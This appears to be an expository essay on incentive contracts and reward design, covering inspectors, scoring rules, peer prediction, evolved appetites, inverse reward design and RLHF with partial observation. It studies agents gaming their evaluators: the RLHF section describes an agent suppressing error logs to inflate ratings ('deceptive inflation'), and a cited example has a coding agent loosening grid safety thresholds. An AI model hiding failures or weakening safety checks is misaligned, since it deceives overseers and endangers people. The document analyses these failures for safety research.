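The factory has to pay more for spotting a fault than for confirming that there isn't one. Shao and Fang (2025), in *Incentivizing Truth Exploration and Honest Reporting*, study an expert who either discovers the truth or learns nothing, and whose chance of discovering it rises with effort. They prove that if the truth eventually comes out, some contract that pays only for correct reports is at least as good for the designer as any other, though the payments can differ from state to state. For the 90% accurate inspector, the smallest payments that make looking worthwhile are about 0.066 for a correct "no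 fault" and 1.25 for a correct "fault". Their ratio is 19 to 1, the same as the odds against a fault, so an inspector who guesses without looking can expect the same payment from either answer. The factory pays 0.1125 on average, of which 0.05 covers the inspector's effort and the rest is what the inspector could have earned by guessing.

These payments depend on the inspector's accuracy, which the factory may not know. An inspector who is right 80% of the time would earn 0.05 after costs by looking but 0.0625 by guessing, so they wouldn't look.

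### Honest reports of nothing

The factory might prefer to ask for a probability, since it can then decide for itself when to stop the line. A quadratic scoring rule pays

m × (1 − (y − r)²)

where r is the reported probability of a fault, y is 1 if there turns out to be a fault and 0 if not, and m sets the scale of the payments. If the inspector believes that the probability is b, the average payment is

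m × (1 − b(1 − b) − (r − b)²)

The last term is smallest when r equals b, so the inspector does best by reporting exactly what they believe. More generally, Shao and Fang define a scoring rule as proper if reporting one's true belief is the best strategy, whatever that belief is.

An honest report may still contain no information. Without looking, the inspector believes there is a 5% chance of a fault. Looking with 90% accuracy either raises this belief to about 32% or lowers it to about 0.6%. The average gain in score is m times the variance of the belief after looking, which is 0.0120, so the gain exceeds the effort cost of 0.05 only if m is above about 4.2. With 80% accuracy, the belief becomes about 17% or 1.3%, and the variance falls to 0.0046, so m has to be above about 10.9.

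A factory that assumed 90% accuracy might set m at 5. An inspector with 80% accuracy would then gain only 0.023 from a look that costs 0.05, and so would report 5% every time without looking. The reports would be sincere and perfectly calibrated, since faults occur in 5% of those moments. A factory that acted on them would run the line permanently and lose 0.5 per moment, compared with 0.29 if the inspector looked.

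In *Portfolio Performance and Agency*, Dybvig, Farnsworth and Carpenter study a related problem, in which a fund manager has a signal that nobody else can verify. The manager may put in too little effort and then pretend that the research was inconclusive. They find that the contract may need an additional reward for reporting extreme signals. An expert who hasn't looked can easily hide this with a neutral report, because an honest expert who found nothing would report the same.

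Simply raising m is expensive if pay can't be negative. At m = 11, the 80% accurate inspector would look, but the factory would pay an average of about 10.5 per moment to save 0.21. It could get the same inspector to look by paying only 0.133 on average for correct answers, but it needs to know the inspector's accuracy to find these cheapest payments.

All of these contracts also require the factory to find out whether there was a fault, but sometimes it has only indirect evidence, such as customer complaints. Xia proves that if the designer could identify how often each state occurs from a very long run of such evidence, then some contract can get the expert to learn whatever the designer wants, however noisy each piece of evidence is. That contract can be arbitrarily expensive, though. Suppose a fault leads to a complaint 30% of the time and a healthy moment leads to one 10% of the time.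 If the factory scores the inspector's forecasts of complaints instead of faults, the forecasts vary only a fifth as much, so their variance is a twenty-fifth as large. For the 90% accurate inspector, m would have to rise from 4.2 to about 104.

### Carroll's guarantee

Most of these contracts work only if the designer knows the expert's options. Carroll (2019), in *Robust incentives for information acquisition*, asks what a designer should offer without that knowledge. The designer must make a decision whose payoff depends on a hidden state, which becomes public later. The expert can learn about the state at a cost and then report. Both sides care only about their average payoff, and the expert's pay can't be negative. The designer knows some of the experiments the expert could run, but there may be others. The designer therefore judges each contract by its worst case, the lowest average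 profit it could yield over every possible set of experiments that includes the known ones.

A simpler version of the problem, about effort instead of information, shows why a guarantee is possible. In an example from Carroll's *Robust Incentives for Effort*, the designer knows that the agent can produce an average output of 90 at a cost of 10, and pays the agent a third of whatever they produce. The agent can earn 30 − 10 = 20 in the known way, and would choose another way only if it paid at least as well. The agent's share of the output is therefore at least 20, and the designer, who keeps two thirds, gets at least 40, whatever the other ways are. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (2026) states the general theorem that a linear contract, which pays a fixed share of output, gives the best worst-case result when the agent may have any actions beyond the known ones.

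A similar calculation works for the inspector. Suppose looking costs 0.01, and the factory knows that the inspector can achieve 90% accuracy at that cost. The factory follows the inspector's recommendation and pays a tenth of what the right decision saves, which is 0.1 for running a healthy line and 1 for stopping a faulty one. An inspector who looks and reports honestly earns 0.1305 on average, or 0.1205 after the cost of looking. Guessing pays at most 0.095. The inspector would only choose a different strategy if it paid at least 0.1205, so the recommendations must save at least 1.205 on average out of a possible 1.45. The factory's total loss, including the inspector's pay, is then at most about 0.37 per moment, compared with 0.5 if it hires nobody and runs the line without inspection.

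The guarantee is weaker when looking costs more. If it costs 0.05, as in the earlier examples, the best share of this kind guarantees only that the total loss stays below about 0.61. A factory that insisted on the guarantee would do better to hire nobody, because protection against every unknown alternative would cost more than the information is worth. But a contract fitted to an inspector known to be 90% accurate would bring the factory's total loss down to about 0.26.

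When the task is to gather information, Carroll finds that the best contract is a modified share, which he calls a restricted-investment contract. The expert names the best decision overall and the best decision from a shorter list that the designer chose in advance. The designer carries out the first but pays the expert a fraction of what the second would have earned in the state that occurred, plus an amount that depends only on that state.

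The short list saves money because pay can't be negative. Suppose the factory could also recall yesterday's goods, at a cost of 20 if nothing was wrong with them. A contract that passed a tenth of this loss on to the inspector would need to add 2 to the inspector's pay in every healthy moment to keep it from going below zero. Leaving recalls off the short list reduces the addition to 0.1, and the factory can still order a recall on the inspector's advice. *Contracts for acquiring information* (2021) suggests also thinking of the restriction as a punishment so heavy that the expert never chooses the excluded decisions.

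Carroll's result seems to contradict Lindbeck and Weibull, who find that a salary plus a share of the project is not the best contract. The results differ mainly because Lindbeck and Weibull's investor knows how much the manager pays for information and can set bonuses and penalties accordingly, while Carroll's designer would have to guess. *Incentivizing Information Acquisition with Worst-Case Guarantees* (2020) also argues that a designer often can't form a reliable prior over what experts can do, and that even with a prior the best contract may be too hard to compute. It shows that paying each of several experts a fixed share of profits limits how far the company can fall short of the ideal outcome.

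However, Carroll's guarantee protects the designer only when the expert has options beyond the known ones, not when the designer has overrated the expert. Suppose the inspector who can look for 0.01 is right only 60% of the time. Under the contract above, looking and reporting honestly would earn 0.077 after costs, while always saying "no fault" earns 0.095. The inspector therefore does the latter, and the factory's total loss is 0.595, well above the promised 0.37. It is safest to include in such a contract only experiments that the expert can certainly perform, even if this weakens the guarantee.

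### Paying experts for agreeing

Sometimes nobody learns the true state before the expert has to be paid, and perhaps nobody ever does. Azrieli (2021), in *Monitoring experts*, gives the examples of a referee judging an academic paper and an expert assessing a proposal to reduce global warming. He suggests hiring several experts and comparing their reports. If the others look and report honestly, their reports tend to be close to the truth, so an expert who wants to match them has a reason to look too.

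Organisations have tried versions of this. In 2013 a programme at the US National Science Foundation had applicants rank each other's proposals, then adjusted the ranking of each applicant's own proposal according to how closely the rankings they gave matched the overall ranking. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, customers can give the same task to several workers and pay only those whose answers match.

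In Azrieli's model, one of two states has occurred, and each expert chooses how much effort to put into learning which. More effort makes an expert's signal more accurate, and the experts' errors are independent given the state. He proves that the cheapest contract for any given levels of effort pays only when all the experts report the same signal. If the designer could see the signals, it would be cheaper still to pay only when everyone receives the signal that was more likely beforehand. But when the signals are private, experts paid this way would do best to report that signal without looking, so the designer has to pay for agreement on either signal.

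Suppose the factory hires two inspectors, each with 90% accuracy and an effort cost of 0.05, and never finds out whether there was a fault. The smallest payments for agreement that make both willing to look are about 0.23 each when both say "no fault" and 1.41 each when both say "fault". If both look and report honestly, the factory pays each about 0.248 on average, which leaves each with about 0.198 after the effort cost. The payment to each is more than twice the 0.1125 the factory would pay one inspector if it could check for faults afterwards.

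The inspectors can also both say "no fault" every time, which earns each of them 0.23 with no effort, more than they earn by looking. An inspector who then starts looking will sometimes disagree with the other and lose the payment. Always saying "no fault" is therefore an equilibrium, as is looking, meaning that no inspector can gain by acting differently alone. If both always say "fault", each earns 1.41, but the factory would notice that the line never runs, whereas a long series of "no fault" reports looks like good news.

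Azrieli acknowledges this problem but replies that experts who can't communicate may find it hard to settle on the same answer, especially when neither answer stands out beforehand, and that looking gives them a natural way to coordinate. This argument is plausible when the two states are about equally likely, but much weaker on the production line, where everybody knows that 95% of moments are healthy and "no fault" is the obvious answer.

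The wider literature on this approach is called peer prediction. Azrieli traces it to Miller and colleagues (2005), who apply a proper scoring rule to pairs of reports, so that each person's report serves as a forecast of another's. Prelec proposed a similar mechanism at about the same time, but he was mainly concerned with honesty rather than effort. Later work changes the rules to make uninformative agreement less attractive, and Azrieli credits Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013) with showing how to do this when workers complete several tasks.

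A simple scheme of this kind pays inspectors when their reports about the same moment agree and subtracts the same amount when their reports about two different moments agree. Inspectors who always say "no fault" agree in both comparisons, so they earn nothing. Inspectors who look and report honestly agree about the same moment 82% of the time and about different moments 76% of the time. The difference is about 0.061 per comparison, so a payment above roughly 0.82 covers the cost of looking. If the inspectors are only 80% accurate, the payment has to be above 1.46, so the factory still has to know roughly how accurate they are.

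Always saying "no fault" remains an equilibrium under this scheme, since an inspector gains nothing by looking if the other one doesn't, but it no longer earns a higher reward than honest work. The inspectors can still get around the scheme if both report "fault" in every odd-numbered minute and "no fault" in every even one. They then always agree about the same moment but agree about different moments only half the time, which earns 0.5 per comparison, about eight times as much as honest work, without any inspection. Checking only for constant answers would miss this, because their reports vary. The scheme rewards anything the inspectors have in common that changes from one moment to the next, whether or not it relates to faults.

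Hiring more inspectors doesn't necessarily help. Azrieli shows that a fixed total amount of effort produces the least information when experts divide it equally. For example, two experts with accuracies of 7/8 and 5/8 are more useful than two with accuracies of 3/4. If even the first bit of effort is burdensome, spreading the work over many experts also requires higher total payments. Having each inspector look for a different fault would avoid duplication, but it would make the inspectors harder to motivate. As the faults become less correlated, the payment needed to motivate inspectors by comparing their reports rises without limit, and if the faults are independent, no comparison can motivate them at all.

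Another option is to use outside evidence. Azrieli describes a proposal by Rahman (2012) in which the principal secretly tells a worker to shirk and punishes the monitor for reporting that the worker worked. Similarly, a factory could secretly cause a fault and see whether the inspector reports it. It could also thoroughly examine one randomly chosen moment in 100 and pay a single inspector only for correct reports about those moments. Keeping the same incentive would require multiplying the earlier payments by 100, to about 6.6 for a correct "no fault" and 125 for a correct "fault". As Azrieli notes about contracts that rely on rare monitoring, such large, infrequent payments are less practical and depend heavily on the expert's attitude to risk.

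## Choosing a reward for an agent whose information is unknown

The designer of an artificial agent can choose the agent's goal, whereas a factory that hires an inspector has to take the inspector's preferences as given and can only decide what to pay for. If the agent interprets its sensors perfectly, the designer can reward it according to the designer's own goal. If it doesn't, a different reward may work better, and finding that reward requires some idea of what the agent gets wrong.

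Economists have studied this problem through human appetites. Natural selection favours traits that leave more surviving descendants, yet people also care about food, warmth and sex for their own sake. Samuelson and Swinkels (2006) explain this in *Information, evolution and utility* by treating evolution as a designer that can adjust what people want but can't easily give them an accurate understanding of the world.

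### Rewarding the act as well as the result

The agent in the model makes a single choice, such as whether to eat something. It succeeds, meaning it survives long enough to reproduce, with probability p if it accepts and probability q if it rejects. The agent receives a noisy signal about each probability and uses the same rule to turn each signal into an estimate.

Its reward has two parts. It gets x for success, which Samuelson and Swinkels set to 1, and y for the act of accepting, whatever happens afterwards. If δ is the agent's estimate of p − q, it accepts when

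y + δ > 0

A positive y is a taste for the act, and a negative y is a distaste for it.

The trouble arises because the agent uses the same rule for both signals, whereas a good reasoner would discount an unreliable signal more than a reliable one. Samuelson and Swinkels argue that evolution can easily adjust a taste for carrots, because people who like them slightly too much or too little leave fewer descendants. Building in knowledge of vitamin A and its effects on the body would be far harder.

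To find the best y, imagine raising it by a tiny amount. The agent then accepts in a few more cases, all of them cases in which δ was just below −y. The increase helps if accepting is really the better choice in those cases on average, and hurts if it isn't. At the best y, the two options are therefore equally good in the cases where the agent is indifferent:

E[p − q | δ = −y] = 0

This assumes that the true gain from accepting never falls, on average, as the agent's estimate of it rises.

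With y = 0, the agent cares only about success. This is best only if the two options are equally good on average when the agent judges them equal. An agent that processes its signals flawlessly meets this condition. One that makes mistakes might meet it by luck, if its wrong acceptances and wrong rejections near that point cancelled out, but almost any small change in the odds would stop them from cancelling out. Samuelson and Swinkels therefore say that, "generically", y = 0 is best only for a flawless processor.

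In one of the paper's examples, rejecting succeeds one time in three. Accepting has a chance of success that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the agent sees that chance exactly. Its signal about rejecting is random noise, also spread evenly from 0 to 1, but the agent treats it as accurate. With y = 0, the agent succeeds 50% of the time, the same as if it always accepted. The best y is 1/3, which raises the success rate to about 52.5%. An agent that knew the true chance of success from rejecting would succeed 55.6% of the time.

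The best y depends on the agent's errors when it is nearly indifferent, which may differ from its average error. Suppose the agent estimates the gain from accepting as δ, and the true gain is 0.1 + 0.5δ. The estimate is usually around 0.4, where the true gain is 0.3, so the agent usually overrates accepting. This doesn't lead to a wrong choice, because accepting is still better than rejecting. When δ is between −0.2 and 0, however, the agent rejects even though accepting is better. The best y is therefore 0.2, which encourages accepting even though the agent already overrates it on average.

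### When the reward overwhelms the signal

Both of the agent's estimates are probabilities, so δ must be between −1 and 1. If y is above 1, the agent always accepts, and if y is below −1, it always rejects. In both cases its policy is constant, whatever its signals are.

Samuelson and Swinkels describe a case in which the agent should ignore its signals and always accept. Rejecting succeeds one time in six, accepting succeeds half the time on average, and both of the agent's signals are noise. With y = 0, the agent accepts about half the time, more or less at random, and succeeds one time in three. With y at 1 or more, it always accepts and succeeds half the time. A good reasoner would always accept without added reward, but this agent needs a reward large enough to stop it acting on noise.

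Now suppose the signal about accepting is exact with probability γ and noise otherwise. The formula for the best y then gives

y = 2 / (3γ)

as long as this is no more than 1. The best y is 0.67 if the signal is always exact, and it reaches 1 when the signal is exact two times in three. If γ is lower than that, accepting is still the better choice even after the most discouraging signals, so the agent should always accept. A designer who underestimates γ may therefore set y too high and get a constant policy from an agent whose signals were worth using.

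The same thing can happen on the production line. Suppose a machine has a 90% accurate sensor but treats it as only 60% accurate. After an alarm, it calculates a 7% chance of a fault, when the true chance is 32%. Under the intended penalties of 10 for a missed fault and 1 for a needless stop, it calculates that stopping would lose about 0.20 more than running, so it keeps running after every alarm.

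The designer could add a bonus for stopping that applies whether or not there is a fault. Any bonus between 0.20 and 0.63 makes the machine stop on alarms and run otherwise, which lowers the average intended cost from 0.5 to 0.145. A bonus above 0.63 makes it always stop, which raises the average intended cost to 0.95. A bonus of 0.4 has no effect on a machine that interprets the same sensor correctly, so it might seem a safe precaution.

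However, another machine may have a sensor that really is only 60% accurate, and estimate that accuracy correctly. The same bonus makes this machine act on alarms that it was right to ignore, which raises the intended cost from 0.5 to 0.58. After any given reading, it has the same beliefs as the machine that underestimates its sensor's accuracy, so the two behave identically under any reward for stops and faults. To choose the right bonus, the designer therefore has to know both what the machine believes and how accurate those beliefs are.

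### A reward that varies with the reliability of the signal

A designer who can't directly measure how reliable an agent's information is may still know something correlated with its reliability. Samuelson and Swinkels use this idea to explain why people find a steak on the table harder to resist than one they would have to hunt for. They suggest that people have fairly good information about whether a particular hunt is too dangerous, because they can observe changes in conditions. People have worse information about whether they can safely skip a meal, since a famine may follow many years of plenty. The taste for steak should therefore override their judgement more strongly when the steak is already there.

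Evolution could achieve this by making it unpleasant to turn down food that is within sight or smell. Samuelson and Swinkels write z for the utility of passing up such an option, so the total incentive to accept is y − z when the option is present and y when it isn't. They call this choice-set dependence because the value of one choice depends on what else is available.

In Samuelson and Swinkels's numerical example, rejecting has a fixed 1/2 chance of success, but the agent's signal about it is noise. Accepting has an average chance of 9/16, and the agent sees the exact chance each time. For the steak on the table, that chance varies only between 3/8 and 3/4, and the best push is 3/8. For the hunt, it varies between 1/8 and 1, so the agent's information matters more, and the best push is only 1/8. Evolution can produce both pushes by setting y to 1/8 and z to −1/4. But better information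 doesn't always call for a smaller push. In another of their examples, only the agent with the better information needs one.

Similarly, the designer of the production line could give the bonus for stopping only to the machines that underrate their sensors if, say, those machines all came from one factory. The cue, here the factory, has to be something the designer can observe and the machine can't easily change.

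Choice-set dependence has a drawback, which Samuelson and Swinkels discuss as a problem of self-control. Someone who finds it unpleasant to refuse a visible steak has a reason to avoid steakhouses, even if they would have refused it. Similarly, a machine that loses reward for running through an alarm it has seen would gain by not seeing it. A reward meant to correct how an agent uses a signal can therefore encourage the agent to avoid the signal.

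Samuelson and Swinkels also give a reason to ignore information regardless of its average accuracy. Many people stay afraid of snakes even after hearing that a swamp has none. If they cross it and the information is wrong, a bite may kill them before they can learn from the mistake, whereas a bad mushroom will usually make them ill first, so they learn to stop eating it. A fear that no reassurance can remove may therefore be useful for snakes but not for mushrooms. This explanation is plausible, but they wrote it to fit fears that people were already known to have, so it is weak evidence for the model.

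### Putting the designer's knowledge into the reward

*Biology and the Arguments of Utility* (Rayo and Robson, 2012) starts from the same question about appetites but gives the agent a different weakness. The agent interprets its own signal correctly but lacks information that evolution has accumulated over many generations, such as that fatty food is a good source of energy. It does have local information that evolution couldn't supply in advance, such as where the food is today.

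Evolution has information s, and the agent has information t. Two easy solutions would be to tell the agent s or to write a reward that specifies the right action for every possible t. Rayo and Robson reject both as unrealistic, since people are not born knowing the facts of nutrition and are not automatons. In the remaining case, evolution uses s to shape the utility function, and the agent maximises that utility given t.

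They prove that this can lead to exactly the action that someone who knew both s and t would choose. The utility function is fitness plus an extra term that depends only on the action and s. The proof relies on four main conditions:

- Higher values of s and t both point towards a higher state.
- A higher state makes more of each action worthwhile.
- Each extra unit of action brings smaller returns.
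- If there are several kinds of action, doing more of one never makes another less worthwhile.

Suppose the agent has to choose a number x as close as possible to the state σ, and its fitness is −(x − σ)². Evolution and the agent each have a noisy estimate of σ, and neither has any other information. The best choice is a weighted average, λs + (1 − λ)t, where λ is the share of the total precision that comes from s. The agent makes this choice if its utility is

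fitness − (λ / (1 − λ)) × (x − s)²

With s = 10, t = 20 and equally precise estimates, the extra term has a weight of 1 and the agent chooses 15. If s is three times as precise as t, the weight is 3 and the agent chooses 12.5. As t becomes worthless, the weight grows without bound, and in the limit the agent always chooses s, correctly ignoring its own signal.

This success depends on the designer knowing how precise the agent's estimate is. Suppose the designer believes both estimates have an error variance of 1, and so sets the weight at 1. If the variance of the agent's estimate is really 4, the agent's choices will have an average squared error of 1.25. Ignoring the agent's estimate would give 1, and the right weight would give 0.8.

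On the production line, a designer can sometimes avoid this problem. Suppose the machine assumes a fault rate of 5%, but the designer knows that this line is old and has faults 15% of the time. After any sensor reading, the true odds of a fault are then about 3.35 times the odds the machine calculates. Raising the penalty for a missed fault from 10 to 33.5 corrects for this exactly, whatever the sensor's accuracy. The machine then follows a 90% accurate sensor, but with a 60% accurate one it always stops. Always stopping is the right policy at the 15% fault rate, because its expected penalty under the original reward is 0.85, compared with 0.94 for following the sensor.

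This works because the designer has information about how often faults occur, and the machine correctly combines it with how informative its own sensor is. If the machine misjudges its sensor, as agents do in Samuelson and Swinkels's model, the correction fails. Rayo and Robson describe that earlier work as concerned with second-best solutions. Its agents still make mistakes even with the best y, whereas Rayo and Robson's agents make the best possible use of all the information.

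### A limited agent may need a different goal

*Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Singh et al., 2010) divides an agent's surroundings into an external and an internal environment. All reward comes from the internal environment, so the reward is part of the agent's design. Singh, Lewis, Barto and Sorg then posed the optimal reward problem, which is to find the reward that leads an agent to do best by the designer's objective. This reward can differ from the objective if the agent is limited.

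Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, tested this on an agent with poor sensing. The agent is a simulated bird that searches for worms in a nine-cell grid of three dead-end corridors. One worm lies at the end of a corridor, and when the bird eats it, another appears at the end of one of the other two. The designer wants the bird to eat as many worms as possible.

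The bird senses its location and whether it is hungry, but it senses a worm only when the two are in the same cell. It can plan far ahead using a model learned from experience. However, it treats its current observation as a complete description of the world, so it has no record of which corridors it has just searched.

Sorg and colleagues compared a reward for eating alone with one that also rewarded novelty, meaning actions the bird had not taken recently in its current situation. The best weights their search found were 0.147 for eating and 0.989 for novelty. The results below are averages over 200 trials.

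| Type of bird | Worms eaten per 10,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Moves at random | 60 |
| Rewarded only for eating | 0.09 |
| Rewarded for eating and for novelty | 745 |
| Keeps track of where it has searched | 1,153 |

The bird with exactly the designer's objective did far worse than one that moved at random. It probably settled into a routine based on its faulty model, while the random bird kept moving. The bird with the novelty reward still had a model that couldn't predict where the worms were, but it caught about two thirds as many as the bird that kept track of its searches.

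Part of this improvement comes from extra information in the novelty reward, which depends on how long ago the bird last took an action. The bird can't observe this itself, so the reward gives it a crude memory. A designer who could add memory directly would do even better, as the last row shows.

In another experiment, the bird could see the worm from anywhere, and Sorg and colleagues varied how far ahead it could plan. Once it could plan eight steps ahead, rewarding it only for eating worked as well as any other reward. They conjecture that an agent without limits never benefits from a reward that differs from the designer's objective. This conjecture agrees with Samuelson and Swinkels's result that y = 0 is best for a flawless processor.

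The two experiments also show how badly an agent can perform when its designer misjudges what it can sense. A designer who tested the reward on a bird with full sight would see no reason to add anything to the reward for eating. With that reward alone, a bird that could see only its own cell would catch almost nothing. Sorg and colleagues found the better reward by simulating the limited bird in its environment, which required knowing its limits.

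One alternative is to adjust the reward while the agent is working. Sorg, Singh and Lewis point out in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* that earlier methods did not use the experience an agent gains during its lifetime. Learning from this experience could reveal limits the designer hadn't expected, but someone would still have to measure how well the agent served the designer's objective.

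### Treating the stated reward as evidence

In all of these proposals, the designer has to find a reward that suits the agent's limits. Inverse reward design, the method of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, instead asks the agent to allow for the designer's limits. The agent assumes that the designer chose the stated reward because it would produce good behaviour in the situations the designer had in mind. In simplified form, the probability that a designer with a given intended reward would state a particular reward is proportional to

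exp(β × average intended reward from the behaviour that the designer expects)

where β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. The agent uses Bayes' rule to work backwards from the stated reward to the rewards that the designer may have intended.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this with a simulated robot crossing grass and dirt to reach a target. The designer never considered lava, so the stated reward was not a reliable guide to its value. A robot that took the reward literally often drove through lava, while one that used inverse reward design and planned cautiously mostly avoided it, even when it had no lava detector, only raw readings that differed in pattern from those of familiar terrain. The task was much harder when the robot first had to classify each cell as one of the three terrains the designer knew about, because it sometimes mistook lava for the target.

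In another test, the robot had two sensors that always agreed during the design stage, and the designer relied on only one of them. In the new environment, some cells registered as the target on one sensor and as grass on the other. The literal robot went to these cells. The other robot inferred that the designer would have got the same behaviour by relying on either sensor, so it went to a target on which both agreed.

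The method can therefore handle one kind of misjudged sensor, but only if the agent has correct information about the situation the designer had in mind, including what the designer believed about the agent's sensors. On the production line, the designer who thought the sensor was 99% accurate stated a penalty of 5 for a needless stop, although the intended penalty was 1. Suppose the machine assigns equal prior probability to penalties of 1 and 5, and has the correct values for the missed-fault penalty (10) and its sensor's accuracy (90%).

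If the machine is also given the designer's beliefs, it can infer that either penalty would have produced the same behaviour with a 99% accurate sensor. The stated figure is therefore no evidence of which penalty the designer intended. Averaged over the two penalties, the machine's expected loss is 0.335 if it obeys the sensor and 0.5 if it always runs, so it obeys its alarms.

If the machine instead assumes that the designer knew the sensor's true accuracy, it infers that a designer who wanted it to obey alarms would not have stated a penalty that made it ignore them. With β at 10, inverse reward design then assigns only about a 5% chance to the intended penalty having been 1, which makes the machine more confident in the designer's mistake. The machine expects to lose about 0.507 by obeying the sensor, slightly more than the 0.5 from always running, so it runs through every alarm.

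Cautious planning doesn't reliably solve this. Even a machine given the designer's beliefs will keep running through its alarms if it plans only for the worst case, since obeying them could lose 0.525, while running loses 0.5 either way. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that planning works better when each possible reward is measured relative to what the robot would have received in the designer's original setting. With that adjustment, obeying the alarms scores narrowly better than running, but it isn't very reassuring that the decision depends on such details.

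Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their model of the designer's errors is simple and leaves out systematic biases. Overrating a sensor is a systematic bias, because it distorts every penalty chosen with that sensor in mind. They expect it will be important to ask the designer follow-up questions. The production-line machine could report its sensor's true accuracy and ask whether the designer still wants the same penalties.

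### Contracts when the two sides believe different things

An agent may also be wrong about what its actions lead to. *Contracting with an Agent Under Model Mismatch* (Yılmaz, Villin and colleagues, 2026) studies a designer who knows how an environment really works and hires an agent who doesn't. The designer offers payments that depend on how the state changes from one step to the next. Among the contracts that make a given action look best according to the agent's probabilities, the best one has the lowest average cost according to the true probabilities.

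They calculated such contracts for 20 randomly generated problems, each with five states, three actions and three steps. When the designer and the agent had different beliefs, the designer promised more than when they agreed but paid less on average, because the agent overestimated how much it would collect. The designer ended up better off than with a well-informed agent.

In the earlier inspector examples, the factory has to pay an average of about 0.133 to make inspecting worthwhile for someone who is 80% accurate and knows it. An inspector who is equally accurate but believes the figure is 90% will inspect for an average of only 0.10. An inspector who is 90% accurate but believes the figure is 80% requires an average of 0.15, instead of the 0.1125 that would be enough if they knew their accuracy, and won't inspect if the factory sets payments for their real accuracy.

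Yılmaz and colleagues suggest that a designer who doesn't know what the agent believes can learn it by offering contracts and watching how the agent responds. The designer starts with a finite list of models that the agent might hold and updates each model's probability after every round. Only the agent's actions give information about its model, since what happens next depends on how the environment really works. In simulations with about 300 possible models, the designer identified the agent's model when each round had three steps. With one step per round, the designer sometimes settled on the wrong model because the agent rarely or never visited some states.

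Small errors about the agent's beliefs could lead to large losses, and Yılmaz and colleagues have not yet proved any guarantees for the method. It also assumes that the designer can see every state and action and knows what each action costs the agent. An agent that did the same thing under every contract would reveal little, because many beliefs could explain its behaviour.

### When ignorance does less harm than competence

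So far, the aim has been to help the agent use its information better, but this is desirable only if the reward is close enough to what the designer wants. If someone accidentally reversed the rewards on the production line, a machine with a perfect sensor would stop whenever the line was healthy and run whenever there was a fault, for a loss of 1.45 per moment, the worst possible result. A machine that ignored its sensor would lose at most 0.95 per moment.

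Marklund and colleagues extend this idea to much more capable agents. They compare the best average result of an uninformed policy with that of a capable agent pursuing an uninformed reward, which is a reward that contains no information about what the designer wants. A humanoid robot controlled by an untrained network will probably fall over and lie there. A superintelligent robot maximising the output of an untrained network might rearrange the world to increase that output, which would probably be a disaster.

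They then give a lower bound on how much information a reward must contain to keep a capable agent above some safe level of performance. The bound is the product of two factors. The first depends on how far the safe level is above what an uninformed reward would achieve. For the second, each outcome has an average chance that a capable agent could bring it about if it tried, and the factor is 1 divided by the highest of these averages.

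Suppose outcomes are worth at most 1, the safe level is 0.5, and an uninformed reward's average result plus half a standard deviation is 0.01. The first factor is then only about 2.3 bits. If the agent can reach even the easiest outcome only one time in a million, the reward has to contain at least 2.3 million bits of information about what the designer wants. Most of this information is needed because the agent can't reliably reach any particular outcome, so the reward has to cover many of them.

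The theorem assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so an agent that learns one blackout is bad learns nothing about a slightly different blackout. Real preferences don't have this independence. Marklund and colleagues also prove a version in which outcomes fall into known groups of equal value, and they argue that the amount a designer must specify can still be enormous. But the values of the groups are still independent, so the result probably overstates that amount.

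Limiting an agent's capabilities can also be better than either extreme. Even a reward that contains very little information can lead to better results than the best uninformed policy if the agent pursues it weakly enough and stays close to that policy. This requires that the reward be suitably chosen and that some of the best uninformed policies turn out better than others in practice.

An agent that ignores its inputs isn't necessarily safe, since a constant policy can still be informed. The television producer, for example, knew all the odds and always made script A. An uninformed policy can also vary with its inputs, as an untrained network's usually does, even though the network contains no information about the environment or the designer's true reward.

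A constant policy can therefore be dangerous. In one of Marklund and colleagues' examples, a coding agent that manages an energy grid loosens the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, because its reward counts outages. If training had taught the agent where those thresholds were and how to change them, it could carry out the same steps whatever the grid's sensors reported and still cause a blackout.

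## Rewards based on a partial view of the agent's work

An agent with excellent sensors can learn to ignore them if whoever scores its work sees less than it does. For example, a software assistant may run hundreds of commands and leave its user a short log. If the user's rating becomes the agent's reward, training favours whatever makes the log look good.

Lang and colleagues study this problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training language models on people's preferences. An evaluator compares two of the agent's runs and picks the better one. A program fits a reward to many such choices, and the agent learns to maximise that reward. Earlier analyses assumed the evaluator saw everything that happened in each run.

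### What the evaluator believes

Let h be everything that happens in a run, G(h) its true value to the evaluator, and v(h) the part that the evaluator sees. The evaluator can't tell which of several runs produced this view, so they assign a belief B(h′ | v) to each possible run h′ and value the view at the average:

G_obs(h) = Σ B(h′ | v(h)) G(h′)

In the model, the evaluator usually prefers the run with the higher G_obs, and more reliably when the difference is larger. The program that fits the reward treats these preferences as if the evaluator had seen both runs in full. With enough comparisons, it therefore recovers G_obs instead of G, apart from a constant that doesn't matter. The agent then maximises its average apparent value, J_obs, rather than its average true value, J_U.

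The evaluator overestimates a run if G_obs(h) is above G(h), and underestimates it if G_obs(h) is below G(h). Lang and colleagues use these errors to define two failures, each relative to some reference policy:

- Deceptive inflation means that the agent increases the evaluator's average overestimate and has a higher J_obs.
- Overjustification means that the agent reduces the evaluator's average underestimate but has a lower J_U.

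An agent overjustifies when it sacrifices too much to make its good work visible. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how much they did last week, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

### Hiding errors and proving innocence

In one example, an agent has to install a graphics driver and then CUDA, Nvidia's software for running general computations on its graphics chips. Installing the driver adds 1 to the reward. If the agent then tries to install CUDA, success adds 10 and failure subtracts 5. If the agent suppresses error messages, a failure leaves no trace in the log but subtracts 6 instead of 5, because the evaluator dislikes hidden failures.

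If a log confirms the driver but doesn't mention CUDA, the agent may have stopped after the driver, for a total of 1, or hidden a failure, for a total of −5. An evaluator who considers these equally likely estimates the total at −2. A log that shows a failure is worth −4, so this evaluator rates every failure higher when the agent hides it.

The table gives the averages, calculated from Lang and colleagues' formulas, for two cases. In the first, CUDA installs successfully half the time and the evaluator puts the chance that silence conceals a failure at 50%. In the second, it installs successfully one time in ten and the evaluator puts that chance at 90%.

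| What the agent does after installing the driver | True value, first case | Apparent value, first case | True value, second case | Apparent value, second case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Tries CUDA and logs any error | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
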